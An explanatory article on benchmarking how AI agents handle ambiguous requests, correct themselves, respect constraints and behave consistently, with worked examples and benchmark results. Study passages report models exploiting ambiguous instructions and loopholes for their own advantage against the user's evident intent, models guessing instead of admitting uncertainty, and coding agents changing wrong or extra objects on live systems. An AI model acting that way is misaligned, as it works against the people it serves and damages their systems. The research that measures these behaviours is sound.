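# Measuring ambiguity handling, self-correction, constraint compliance and consistency in AI evaluation

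## The four capabilities and how a benchmark scores a model

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece based on everything before it. Developers, buyers and governments compare these models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the responses. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST, describes automated benchmarks as a common measurement tool that is particularly useful when time, expertise or money is short, but that cannot serve every evaluation purpose.

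The four capabilities concern how a model does a task more than what it knows. Ambiguity handling is how it responds to an unclear request. Self-correction is fixing its own mistakes. Constraint compliance is keeping to the limits the user set, and consistency is doing the same task the same way each time. To measure them, a tester needs a description of behaviour that an independent observer could see, and a procedure for turning those observations into a number.

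### The parts of a benchmark

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. Its example is GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Nobody can observe that directly, so the benchmark has models give short answers to word problems (the task) and checks whether each answer exactly matches the stored one (the metric). People then use the score to make a claim about reasoning.

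A benchmark contains a list of questions or problems, called items. Software puts each item into a prompt, which is the complete text the model receives and often includes instructions about format. A checker then compares the model's reply with an answer key or, if there is no single right answer, applies another test, such as running a piece of code to see whether it works. A scoring rule converts the result into a number, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and the headline figure is the average over all items. For example, a model that gets 800 of 1,000 items right scores 80%.

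Bean and colleagues point out that a benchmark's items are a small sample of the possible items, and that the sample can mislead. An exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't show that the test-taker can handle awkward numbers. Averaging also loses information, since two models can both score 80% and fail on entirely different items.

### From a single answer to a run through tools

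GSM8K needs one reply per item, but many current systems do more than reply. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, defines an AI agent as a system that pursues goals autonomously. An agent uses tools such as a web browser or a code runner, and it works in a loop, deciding how to complete the task.

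The loop runs through a harness, the software around the model that manages its context (the text it can see) and carries out its tool calls. The harness sends the model the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. The model writes something like `search_restaurants("Friday", 8)`. The harness recognises this as a tool call, runs the search, appends the results to the context and calls the model again. This repeats until the model writes a final message to the user.

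Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates two things a tester can score in an agent's run. The transcript is the full record of messages and tool calls, and the outcome is the state of the environment when the run ends. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The harness controls what the model sees and can do, so an agent's score measures the model and the harness together.

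### One request, four capabilities

Take an office agent that can read the user's calendar, search restaurants and make reservations. The user writes: "Book dinner for the team on Friday for under €200, and confirm in at most 50 words."

This request is underspecified, meaning it lacks information the agent needs to carry it out as intended. The user hasn't said how many people are coming, and if they write late on a Thursday, "Friday" could mean the next day or the following week. The agent can fill some gaps itself, for instance by opening the calendar and finding a team event with eight guests. If the calendar has no such event, only the user knows. Evaluators then look for a clarification, an explicit question to the user about information or permission the task needs, such as "This Friday or next, and for how many?" In observable terms, *ambiguity handling* means asking such a question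 when the gap matters and nothing else can fill it, and going ahead without one when the request is complete.

Suppose the agent learns that eight people are coming, picks a restaurant with a €26 set menu and notes a total of €198 instead of €208. It shows *self-correction* if it later fixes the figure, and looks for a cheaper restaurant, without the user pointing out the mistake. This is called intrinsic self-correction when the agent finds the mistake by checking its own work, with no outside information about whether it was right. Mistakes are easier to spot with outside evidence, such as a confirmation for Saturday from the restaurant's system. Revision can also make an answer worse, as when an agent doubts a correct total of €192 and changes it to €202.

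A constraint is a stated condition on the output or on the actions taken, separate from the task itself. The dinner request has two constraints, the price limit on the booking and the 50-word limit on the message. *Completion* means the agent finished the task, *constraint compliance* means it broke no constraint, and *success* means both. An agent that books a table at €230 and sends a 20-word confirmation completes the task but breaks the price limit. An agent that books nothing and apologises in a dozen words breaks neither constraint, so compliance alone can make an agent that does very little look better than it is.

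*Consistency* is the degree to which a second run matches the first when the request, the calendar and the free tables are the same. A difference in how the agent words its confirmation hardly matters, but it matters a good deal if the agent makes a reservation in one run and asks about the date in the other. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that can vary: whether the agent succeeds, which actions it takes, and how much time and money it uses. A consistent agent can still be wrong, for example if it books the €230 table every time.

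### Making a definition operational

Those descriptions still leave a lot to the observer's judgement. An operational test removes most of that freedom by specifying the model's input, the behaviour to record and how to score it before anyone runs the model. For example, Rabanser and colleagues measure compliance by first writing down the constraints. A language model then lists the violations in each task, and the score is the share of tasks with no listed violations.

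For the dinner request, four such tests might look like this:

| Capability | What the agent receives | What the tester records | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity handling | The request, with an empty calendar and no list of team members | Every question to the user, and when the agent made the booking | A question about the number of guests comes before the booking |
| Self-correction | Its own plan, with eight €26 menus totalled at €198, and an instruction to check it | The total before and after the check | The new total is €208 and the agent drops the restaurant |
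| Constraint compliance | The request with date and number of guests filled in | The price in the reservation system; the length of the message | Price below €200 and no more than 50 words |
| Consistency | The completed request, several times, from the same starting state | The result of each run | Every run ends the same way |

Another tester could fill in almost any cell differently. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem like those social scientists face, with debates about both the concept and how to operationalise it. Testers may disagree about the concept, such as whether a good assistant should ask about the date or assume the coming Friday. They may also disagree about the operational rule, such as whether "I'll take this Friday unless you object" counts as a question. Even the word limit needs a rule, because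 some programs count "7:30 pm" as one word and others count it as two.

The ambiguity test in the table is also flawed, because an agent that always asks about the number of guests would pass. Anthropic's guide recommends testing both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it should not. Here that means adding an otherwise identical request that states the number of guests, and marking the agent down if it still asks.

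### Three kinds of scorer

A program is the cheapest scorer. It counts the words in the confirmation, reads the price from the reservation system and returns the same verdict on the same record every time. But a checker that searches the message for "€180" will reject "180 euros", and no simple program can tell whether a question to the user was sensible.

Testers check the other scorers against human raters, especially where the work needs expert judgement. But human raters are slow and expensive, and they do not always agree with one another.

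A model judge is a language model that grades another model's output, usually using a written rubric that lists what each score requires. It can grade more free text than any team of people could. But it may grade the same text differently on different occasions, and its grades need to be checked against human ones. The International Network asks evaluators to do this on a representative sample. It also warns that automating a test can shift it towards what a machine scores easily and away from what the tester wanted to know.

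Most agent tests combine the three scoring methods. In the dinner example, a program would check the price and the word count, a model judge would decide whether the agent asked about the missing information, and a person would review some of the judge's decisions.

### Why the same prompt can produce different outputs

Two runs of the dinner request may well differ even if nothing has changed in the calendar or the restaurants. Much of the difference starts with sampling. The model computes a score for every token (a word or fragment of a word) in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, its probability is

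$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is a setting that makes the draw more or less adventurous. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy customer-support agent with four possible next steps and invented scores: look up the order (2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask a clarifying question (1.0) or deny the request (−1.0). At $T = 1$ the probabilities come to about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. So this agent, with the same message in front of it, asks for clarification in roughly one run in seven and does something else in the rest. Halving the temperature cuts the chance of a question to 4%, and doubling it raises the chance to 21%.

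A model's outputs can differ between runs even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the highest-scoring token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this to how servers handle rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The same prompt can therefore produce very slightly different token scores at quiet and busy times. When two tokens have almost equal scores, that difference is enough to swap their order, and the rest of the text may then diverge. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists evaluation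 set-ups and model judges among the practices that rely on the mistaken assumption that the prompt and decoding method determine the output.

In a chat, one different token may do no more than replace a word with a synonym. In an agent, as Hydari and Iqbal explain, it can change a tool call, then the tool's reply, then every later step. The agent's environment can also change between runs, since a restaurant with a free table at noon may have none an hour later. To measure the agent's own consistency, testers have to restore the calendar and the restaurants to the same state before each run, or they will blame the agent for changes in its environment.

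### Validity and reliability of a score

A score's usefulness depends on the test's validity and reliability. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) defines validity as the degree to which a test measures what its designers meant it to measure, and reliability as the degree to which it gives stable results when repeated.

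A test can be reliable without being valid, or the reverse. A program that scored ambiguity handling by counting question marks would be perfectly reliable, because it would always return the same number for the same transcripts. It would also be nearly useless, because it would give a point to "Shall I order wine?" and none to "Please tell me how many people are coming." Zhou and colleagues call the first fault a lack of specificity, where a measure picks up things it should leave out, and the second a lack of sensitivity, where it misses things it should capture. Conversely, an experienced office manager who reads a single run carefully may judge the right thing but reach a different verdict on the next run because the agent behaved differently.

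A test may measure ambiguity handling well in a simulated office and still predict little about a real one, where users write half-sentences and answer questions late. The International Network uses "external validity" for how well results carry over to real settings, and distinguishes it from construct validity, which is whether the test measures the intended concept.

Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" in a second sense, for a property of the agent that includes consistency. A measurement can be reliable even when the agent is erratic. If an agent succeeds in about half of 200 runs of the same task, and in about half of another 200, the measurement is stable and shows that the agent is inconsistent. With only one run per task, the tester cannot tell whether the next run would have had the same result.

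## Why standard benchmark suites leave these capabilities out

Leaderboards and model developers usually present results for a suite, a group of benchmarks whose scores appear together. The best-known suites test knowledge, mathematics and programming in depth but barely test the four capabilities. Much of this gap comes from ordinary decisions that make tests fair and cheap to run, and their scores easy to compare.

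### From a messy request to a clean test item

Suppose a benchmark writer wants to use the dinner request from the previous section. A reviewer would object that "Friday" has two readings and that the number of guests is missing, so the writer would drop the item or rewrite it as "Book dinner for eight on Friday 12 June for under €200". The new version is a better item because it has a definite answer, but it no longer tests whether the agent notices that something is missing.

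τ-bench simulates a customer-service desk where an agent talks to a user and changes bookings in a database. An outside check found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous specifications, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26 in their study of agent reliability. Excluding the faulty tasks was right for their purpose, since an agent shouldn't lose points because of a wrong answer key, but it also removed some ambiguous requests of the kind real customers write.

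Test formats also limit what benchmarks can measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts code 445 benchmark papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and found that about 40% of the benchmarks used multiple-choice questions for some of their items. A model answering a multiple-choice question can't ask what the question means. In a free-text format it can ask, but a one-turn test gives it no reply and no chance to revise its answer. The model may well catch a mistake in its working before it answers, but the score doesn't show this.

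Marking answers only as right or wrong doesn't measure how a model reached them. SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 software problems taken from GitHub, counts a patch as correct if it passes the project's tests. An agent that fixes two of its own bugs along the way gets the same score as one that made none. An agent that explains that the problem description is unclear, instead of submitting a patch, gets the same zero as one that submits a wrong patch.

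Running each task once hides how much results vary between runs. According to Rabanser and colleagues, agent benchmarks typically report one accuracy figure from one run in a fixed environment. Five runs would cost about five times as much, which is an obstacle when each run involves dozens of tool calls. Even simpler precautions are rare. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, rightly cautions that the lack of these checks doesn't make every reported difference noise. Without them, though, readers can't tell which differences are noise.

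Cost also affects which kinds of answers benchmarks use. In the same 445 papers, 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the scoring, and 40.7% used nothing else. Model judges appeared in 17.1% and human ratings in 13.0%. Exact matching is nearly free, but it needs a short answer with a known form, which a clarifying question to the user doesn't have. Sometimes the scoring method is an explicit criterion for choosing tasks. BIG-Bench Hard consists of 23 tasks from a much larger collection, and one condition for inclusion was that a task allowed multiple-choice or exact-match grading.

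These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The gap between 81.3% and 17.1% is too wide for their disagreement to matter much.

### What a guess is worth

The usual scoring rule also rewards guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this to explain why models keep producing hallucinations, or plausible false statements.

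Say a model has an answer with a 30% chance of being right. Under plain accuracy, a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0. Guessing is worth 0.3 points on average, and "I don't know" is worth nothing. Now suppose a wrong answer costs 3 points. The guess is worth

$$0.3 \times 1 - 0.7 \times 3 = -1.8$$

and the model does better to admit that it doesn't know. In general, if $p$ is the chance of being right and $L$ is the penalty for an error, guessing pays when

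$$p - (1-p)L > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and "I don't know" earns 0, answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 75%. With no penalty for wrong answers, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

The effect is large over a whole test. Suppose two models can each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and have a 30% chance of guessing each of the rest. The model that always guesses can expect to score 72%, while the one that abstains on the rest scores 60%. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, the guessing model ends up with about −120 points and the abstaining model with 600.

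A clarifying question scores zero, just as "I don't know" does. If the answer key for the dinner request says 12 June, an agent that asks "This Friday or next?" fails, while one that picks between the two Fridays at random passes half the time.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered nearly everything and got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini scored higher on accuracy, although it made almost four times as many errors. When the prompt explained that declining would earn nothing, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% of the questions and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. Its lower score in the ordinary test came from declining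 to guess and had little to do with how much it knew.

The incentive matters because developers use scores to choose data, training methods and models, and it can also enter training directly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, points out that most reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards only correctness, so it doesn't penalise guesses. The researchers have the model state its confidence and add a Brier score penalty to the reward. The penalty is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A model with a 30% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.21 if it states 30% confidence, and 0.57 if it states 90%. The researchers report that this method improves accuracy and calibration, which is how well confidence matches results.

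### Telling the model what an error costs

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that several national exams have used. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, and that the benchmarks people already watch should include it, because a separate hallucination test has little influence alongside a dozen accuracy scores. The prompt would tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, and would state that each error loses $t/(1-t)$ points. Thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% give penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points.

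Stating the threshold avoids an argument about how bad an error is. The harm can range from slight, for a wrong acronym, to fatal, for a wrong load limit on a lift. If the tester doesn't disclose the penalty, either a cautious model or a bold one can score highest, depending on what penalty the tester chose.

The 2026 article reports a trial of four leading models on SimpleQA. The researchers added a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice, checks whether the answers agree, and declines to answer if they don't. Each cell gives the score without the safeguard, then with it.

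| Model | Accuracy, scoring rule not stated | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer would drop the safeguard based on the middle column but keep it based on the right-hand column. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the safeguard scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. Even when given the rule, they answered far more questions than their accuracy justified.

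Using a safeguard also raised scores slightly when the stated penalty was zero, but this is weaker support because the researchers had replaced the original safeguard with one that picks the better of two answers and never declines.

Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test without one is closer to ordinary use. A model might follow a stated threshold perfectly and still give confident guesses when the prompt doesn't include one. The proposal also does little for ambiguity. Their 2025 paper describes a user who asks about phones and means landlines, and a model that answers about mobile phones. In their theory, whether an answer is an error depends only on the prompt and response, so this one can't count as an error. Extra credit for "I don't know" wouldn't help the user much either. The useful reply is to ask which kind of phone the user means,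 and a test can score that properly only if someone can answer the question.

### What reviews and inventories have found

McIntosh, Susnjak and colleagues (2024) noticed these gaps early. In *Inadequacies of Large Language Model Benchmarks in the Era of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, they examined 23 benchmarks available up to October 2023, recording whether each weakness was present and whether the benchmark's creators had dealt with it. They found what they call response variability in 22 of the 23. Much of this is sensitivity to format. They cite evidence that changing the option labels from (A) to [A], or adding spaces, can shift accuracy by about 5%. They also observe that many benchmarks assess only a model's first attempt. The counts depend on the reviewers' judgement and describe an early generation of tests.

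Ni, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached related conclusions in a larger review, *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks*. They sorted 283 benchmarks into those for general capabilities, particular fields such as law, and particular targets such as safety or agents. They list two missing areas: "process credibility", which concerns how a model gets to its answer, and environments that change during the test. They also say the field still lacks systematic evaluation of whether models follow instructions.

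A review of hundreds of benchmarks can misrepresent the few that people look at. Stanford University's HELM project contains hundreds of evaluations but shows a handful on its front page. Kalai and colleagues therefore reviewed four prominent leaderboards in June 2025.

| Leaderboard | Contents | Coverage of the four capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | MMLU-Pro, GPQA, Omni-MATH, IFEval, WildBench | Constraints on text, through IFEval |
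| Open LLM Leaderboard (updates ended in 2025) | MMLU-Pro, GPQA, IFEval, BIG-Bench Hard, MATH (level 5), MuSR | Constraints on text, through IFEval |
| SWE-bench | Software problems from GitHub | None scored separately |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 questions from dozens of academic fields | None; reports calibration as an extra |

Nine of the ten benchmarks here give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, where a model judge grades replies to real user chats out of 10. Admitting ignorance may get 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair answer containing factual errors gets 5 or 6. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) criticizes right-or-wrong grading for the same reason, but the eight benchmarks it names are all among these ten, so it adds little independent evidence.

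Of the four capabilities, constraint compliance is covered best. IFEval includes prompts for outputs such as a summary of at least 300 words with no commas, and a program checks each condition. But these conditions apply to text, and none of the ten benchmarks separately scores whether an agent obeys limits on its actions, such as spending no more than €200.

The calibration score in Humanity's Last Exam is an imperfect measure of how a model handles the limits of its knowledge. A model would get a perfect calibration score if it gave the user wrong answers to all 2,500 questions and attached 0% confidence to each.

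The closest thing to an ambiguity test was BBQ, a social bias test on HELM's separate safety leaderboard. One BBQ question describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell, but that answer is one of the listed options, so the model never has to point out the ambiguity unprompted.

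In mid-2025, none of these headline benchmarks gave the model an incomplete request and a user who could complete it, compared its answers before and after revision, or reported how often repeated runs agreed. More specialised tests do some of this. τ-bench has a simulated user and rules the model must follow, and HiL-Bench deliberately leaves out information that only the user can supply.

Developers' own reports drew on much the same list. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results on GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and OpenAI has published results on those three and on IFEval. More recently, Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so guessing is worthwhile only above 50% confidence. The test format is still limited to one turn.

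### Would better models do all this anyway?

Separate tests would be unnecessary if the four behaviours came with general capability. Rabanser and colleagues address a version of this objection in an appendix. They grant that a model with 100% accuracy is consistent by definition, since it always succeeds. But they argue that agents are still far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers write harder benchmarks as models improve, so agents will usually still fail some tasks.

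An accuracy score below 100% doesn't show whether an agent fails the same tasks each time. Two agents might each complete 80 of 100 tasks. If the first always fails the same 20, its owner can learn to give those to a person. If the second has an 80% chance of completing each task on any run, its owner can't predict which ones will fail. Over five runs, the first agent completes the same 80 tasks every time, while the second completes only about 33 tasks in all five, because $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$.

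Some evidence supports the objection. Zhou and colleagues found that models built to reason at length before answering improved at logic and, more surprisingly, at modelling people's minds, which should help them guess what a user wants. In Rabanser and colleagues' tests, newer models broke fewer constraints but were only slightly more consistent.

Whether a perfect benchmark score makes a separate test unnecessary depends on the capability. If the checker tests for a constraint, such as a price limit, an agent that passes every task must be complying with it. An agent that is always right the first time has no errors to correct. But if the benchmark contains only complete questions, a perfect score doesn't measure how the agent handles incomplete ones.

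Rising scores on the usual benchmarks are also hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues had a model rate how much 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks require each of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge. Most of the benchmarks required no modelling of other minds. Others required several abilities at once. For example, a civil-service exam meant to test logical reasoning also required considerable ability in many other areas. A higher average score on such a benchmark could come from better factual knowledge alone.

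Some gaps will also remain however capable models become. Kalai and colleagues note in the 2026 article that web search and larger models can't supply a birthday that nobody has published. Similarly, when the calendar is empty, even a very capable agent has to ask how many guests are coming to dinner.

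## Testing whether a model notices an ambiguous or incomplete request

To test whether an agent will ask for missing information, such as the number of guests at a dinner, a tester needs a request that leaves it out. Testers either collect questions that are naturally unclear or take a complete task and remove, blur or contradict one piece of it. Collected questions are closer to the way people write, but with an altered task, the tester knows exactly what was changed and can still use the original answer key.

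### Collecting ambiguous questions

AmbigQA (2020) lists the possible answers to an ambiguous question and rewords the question to fit each one. ClariQ (2020) covers asking clarifying questions in open-ended dialogue. CLAMBER (2024) tests whether language models can identify and clarify ambiguous requests for information.

AmbigQA and ClariQ deal with questions that have several valid readings, each with its own complete answer. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *LHAW* that both use short exchanges, where asking for clarification takes almost no time or effort. When an agent is partway through a task of a hundred steps, asking interrupts someone and stops the work until they reply, but a wrong guess can spoil every later step.

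### Recognising ambiguity and acting on it

The most direct test is to show a model a sentence and ask whether it is ambiguous. *Trick or Neat* (Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,529 sentences, 671 of them ambiguous. "The man saw the woman with the telescope" has two readings, but only one is plausible if "book" replaces "telescope". On sentences of this type, four small open models averaged between 36% and 53% accuracy. The best, Gemma, got its score by answering "yes" almost every time, which worked about half the time because about half of these sentences were ambiguous.

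The models' internal activations contained more information about ambiguity than their answers did. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on those activations, told ambiguous from unambiguous sentences with over 90% accuracy at some points in the network. This evidence is limited because the probe saw only 142 variants of the telescope sentence and may have learned which nouns name things people look through.

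A model can also correctly answer a question about what a request means and still act on the wrong reading. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many objects as possible but to comply with the user, who then asked for "some" of the objects. Llama 3.1 70B handed over a single object in 318 of 480 trials. When asked in a multiple-choice question whether the user wanted one object or more than one, it chose "more than one" every time.

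A second experiment used rules of the form "A and B or C", which can be read as "(A and B) or C" or as "A and (B or C)". In a card game where the two readings could earn different numbers of points, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to choose whichever earned it more, though far from always. In control hands, both readings gave the same, less profitable result. Claude followed the rule in 93% of those, so it could parse the rule and wasn't simply picking the option with more points.

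These experiments show that recognising an ambiguity and handling it well are separate abilities. They don't show how often a model does one without the other in ordinary work, because the prompts gave the models a reason to misread the user. Still, asking a model questions about ambiguity is a poor test of how it will handle ambiguity during a task.

### Removing one piece from a complete task

LHAW turns existing agent tasks into incomplete ones. Pu and colleagues start with tasks from three benchmarks, which cover office work, software repair and the use of online tools. They keep the tasks that current models can get at least halfway through when nothing is missing, so a drop in the score is due more to the missing information than to the difficulty of the task.

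A language model first splits the request into segments and labels each as part of the goal, a constraint, an input (such as which file to use) or background context. It rates how critical each segment is and how easily an agent could guess it, using 0, 0.5 or 1 for both. The priority for removal is

$$\text{priority} = \text{criticality} \times (1 - \text{guessability}).$$

In the dinner request, the number of guests would score 1 if only the user knows it, and 0 if the calendar lists all the guests.

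The procedure then deletes the chosen segment or replaces it with something vague, such as "the file" or "an appropriate format". The published variants all use deletion, but Pu and colleagues observe that vague wording can be harder for agents. An agent may notice when a file name is missing, but confidently open the wrong file when the request says "the file".

Finally, agents attempt the altered task several times without being able to ask questions. The removal is "outcome-critical" if every attempt fails, "divergent" if results vary, and "benign" if the agents reliably work out what is missing. Pu and colleagues discard variants that have become a different valid task. For example, removing the ages from "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" leaves a valid request for all users. The final set has 285 variants: 121 outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign.

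In the main test, agents have a tool for asking questions of a simulated user, a language model that plays the person who made the request. Scores on the 100 variants from the tool-use benchmark are pass@3, the share of tasks an agent solves in at least one of three runs. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 100% of the original tasks. It solved 47% of the altered tasks without the tool and 78% with it, so asking recovered more than half of the loss.

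Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, vary the wording more systematically. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 tasks that involve operating live software, such as deleting an old branch of code or restarting a service. Each instruction comes in 32 versions, which combine four levels of clarity about the action, four about its target, and two levels of possible damage. This gives 2,208 prompts, including a fully explicit one for each task. The files, tools and correct action stay the same across all 32 versions, so differences in behaviour come from the wording. A program compares the system before and after each run to see what the agent changed.

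How clearly the instruction identified the target mattered most. When it named the target uniquely, the agent did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which it acted. With the vaguest wording ("the old one"), this fell to 8.6%, and the agent changed a wrong object in 75.1% of the runs in which it acted. Agents still acted in 59.5% of runs with the vaguest targets, compared with 70.9% with the clearest. They acted about as often when the operation affected a shared or production system (64.0%) as when it affected a contained one (65.5%).

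Across five pairings of model and harness, agents overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where they acted, meaning they changed the wrong thing or changed more than they needed to. The paper's abstract gives this range as the rate across all runs, but that rate is 27% to 46%. The agents ran with confirmation prompts switched off, so the figures don't predict accident rates where a person approves each step.

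Other benchmarks use the same pairing of complete and incomplete versions, including *AM-Bench* (2026), which has 48 complete tasks and 288 underspecified variants.

### HiL-Bench and gaps that appear during the work

LHAW and UnderSpecBench leave information out of the opening request, but in practice people often find out what they don't know only after they start. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues try to reproduce this in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, published in April 2026. Half of its 300 tasks are software repairs, and half are database questions that the agent answers by writing a query in SQL.

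Human experts placed 1,131 blockers in these tasks, usually three to five in each. A blocker is a deliberate gap that the agent can't resolve without asking. In 42% of blockers, information is missing, as when a question asks for "quick" pit stops but nothing defines "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous, such as "countries in the Middle East", which different users would list differently. The other 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools that names southern ones.

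Every blocker has to meet seven criteria, and failing one is enough for rejection.

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Realism | The gap could plausibly occur in real work |
| Criticality | A solution that ignores it is wrong, not just unpolished |
| Objectivity | There is one exact resolution, such as a specific separator and not "an appropriate separator" |
| Vast search space | The agent can't find the answer by guessing; common defaults such as three retries don't qualify |
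| Independence | Resolving one blocker doesn't reveal the answer to another |
| No contamination | The answer appears nowhere in the files, tests or data the agent can see |
| Non-contrived | The gap grows out of the existing task |

Two automatic checks test whether the blockers work as intended. The first requires the reference models to pass a task no more than 5% of the time when they have no way to ask, which removes tasks that an agent can finish by guessing. The second requires at least one model to pass close to 90% of the time when it has every answer from the start, which removes tasks that are too hard for other reasons.

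Trinh and colleagues tested whether the gaps appear during the work by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the database questions and letting it ask for clarification, but withholding the databases and business rules. It found 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it could explore. The drop was smallest for contradictions because they are often visible in the request itself.

The agent asks its questions through a tool. Behind the tool, a language model compares each question with the list of blockers and returns either the stored answer or the words "irrelevant question". This produces two measures. Question precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker, and blocker recall is the share of blockers that its questions resolve. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

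$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a task has five blockers and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each resolve a different one. Recall is 4/5, or 80%, and precision is 4/50, or 8%. An ordinary average would give this agent 44%, but its Ask-F1 is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.08 \times 0.80}{0.08 + 0.80} \approx 14.5\%.$$

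An agent that resolved the same four blockers with five questions would score 80%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so an agent that asks many useless questions scores low even if it eventually asks the right ones.

As written, the formula counts a reworded repeat of a useful question as relevant. If the agent in the example added 46 such repeats, its precision would rise to 50/96 and its Ask-F1 to 63%, although it would have learned nothing new. Trinh and colleagues avoid this problem in training with a reward that gives 0.3 points for a question that targets a blocker, subtracts 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one, and adds a bonus at the end for the share of blockers found. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way on one type of task improved on held-out tasks of both types, which suggests that it learned more than a list of typical database questions.

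The main results, again as pass@3, are these:

| Model | Tasks | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Blocker recall | Question precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
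| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Coding | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Coding | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Coding | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The paper's text gives slightly different figures, with a best result of 38% on database tasks and 12% on coding when the model had to ask for missing information. By either set of figures, performance was far lower than when the model had full information from the start.

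The two GPT models asked few questions, about half of them useful, and missed most of the blockers. On database tasks, Gemini asked an average of 6.6 questions, compared with 1.0 for GPT-5.3-Codex, and found far more blockers, but nearly two thirds of its questions were irrelevant. Claude had the highest success rate on coding but the lowest Ask-F1. This is possible because success requires finding every blocker, while Ask-F1 gives partial credit. The same requirement lowers the success rates. An agent with an independent 61% chance of finding each of four blockers would find all four in about 14% of runs, since $0.61^4 \approx 0.14$.

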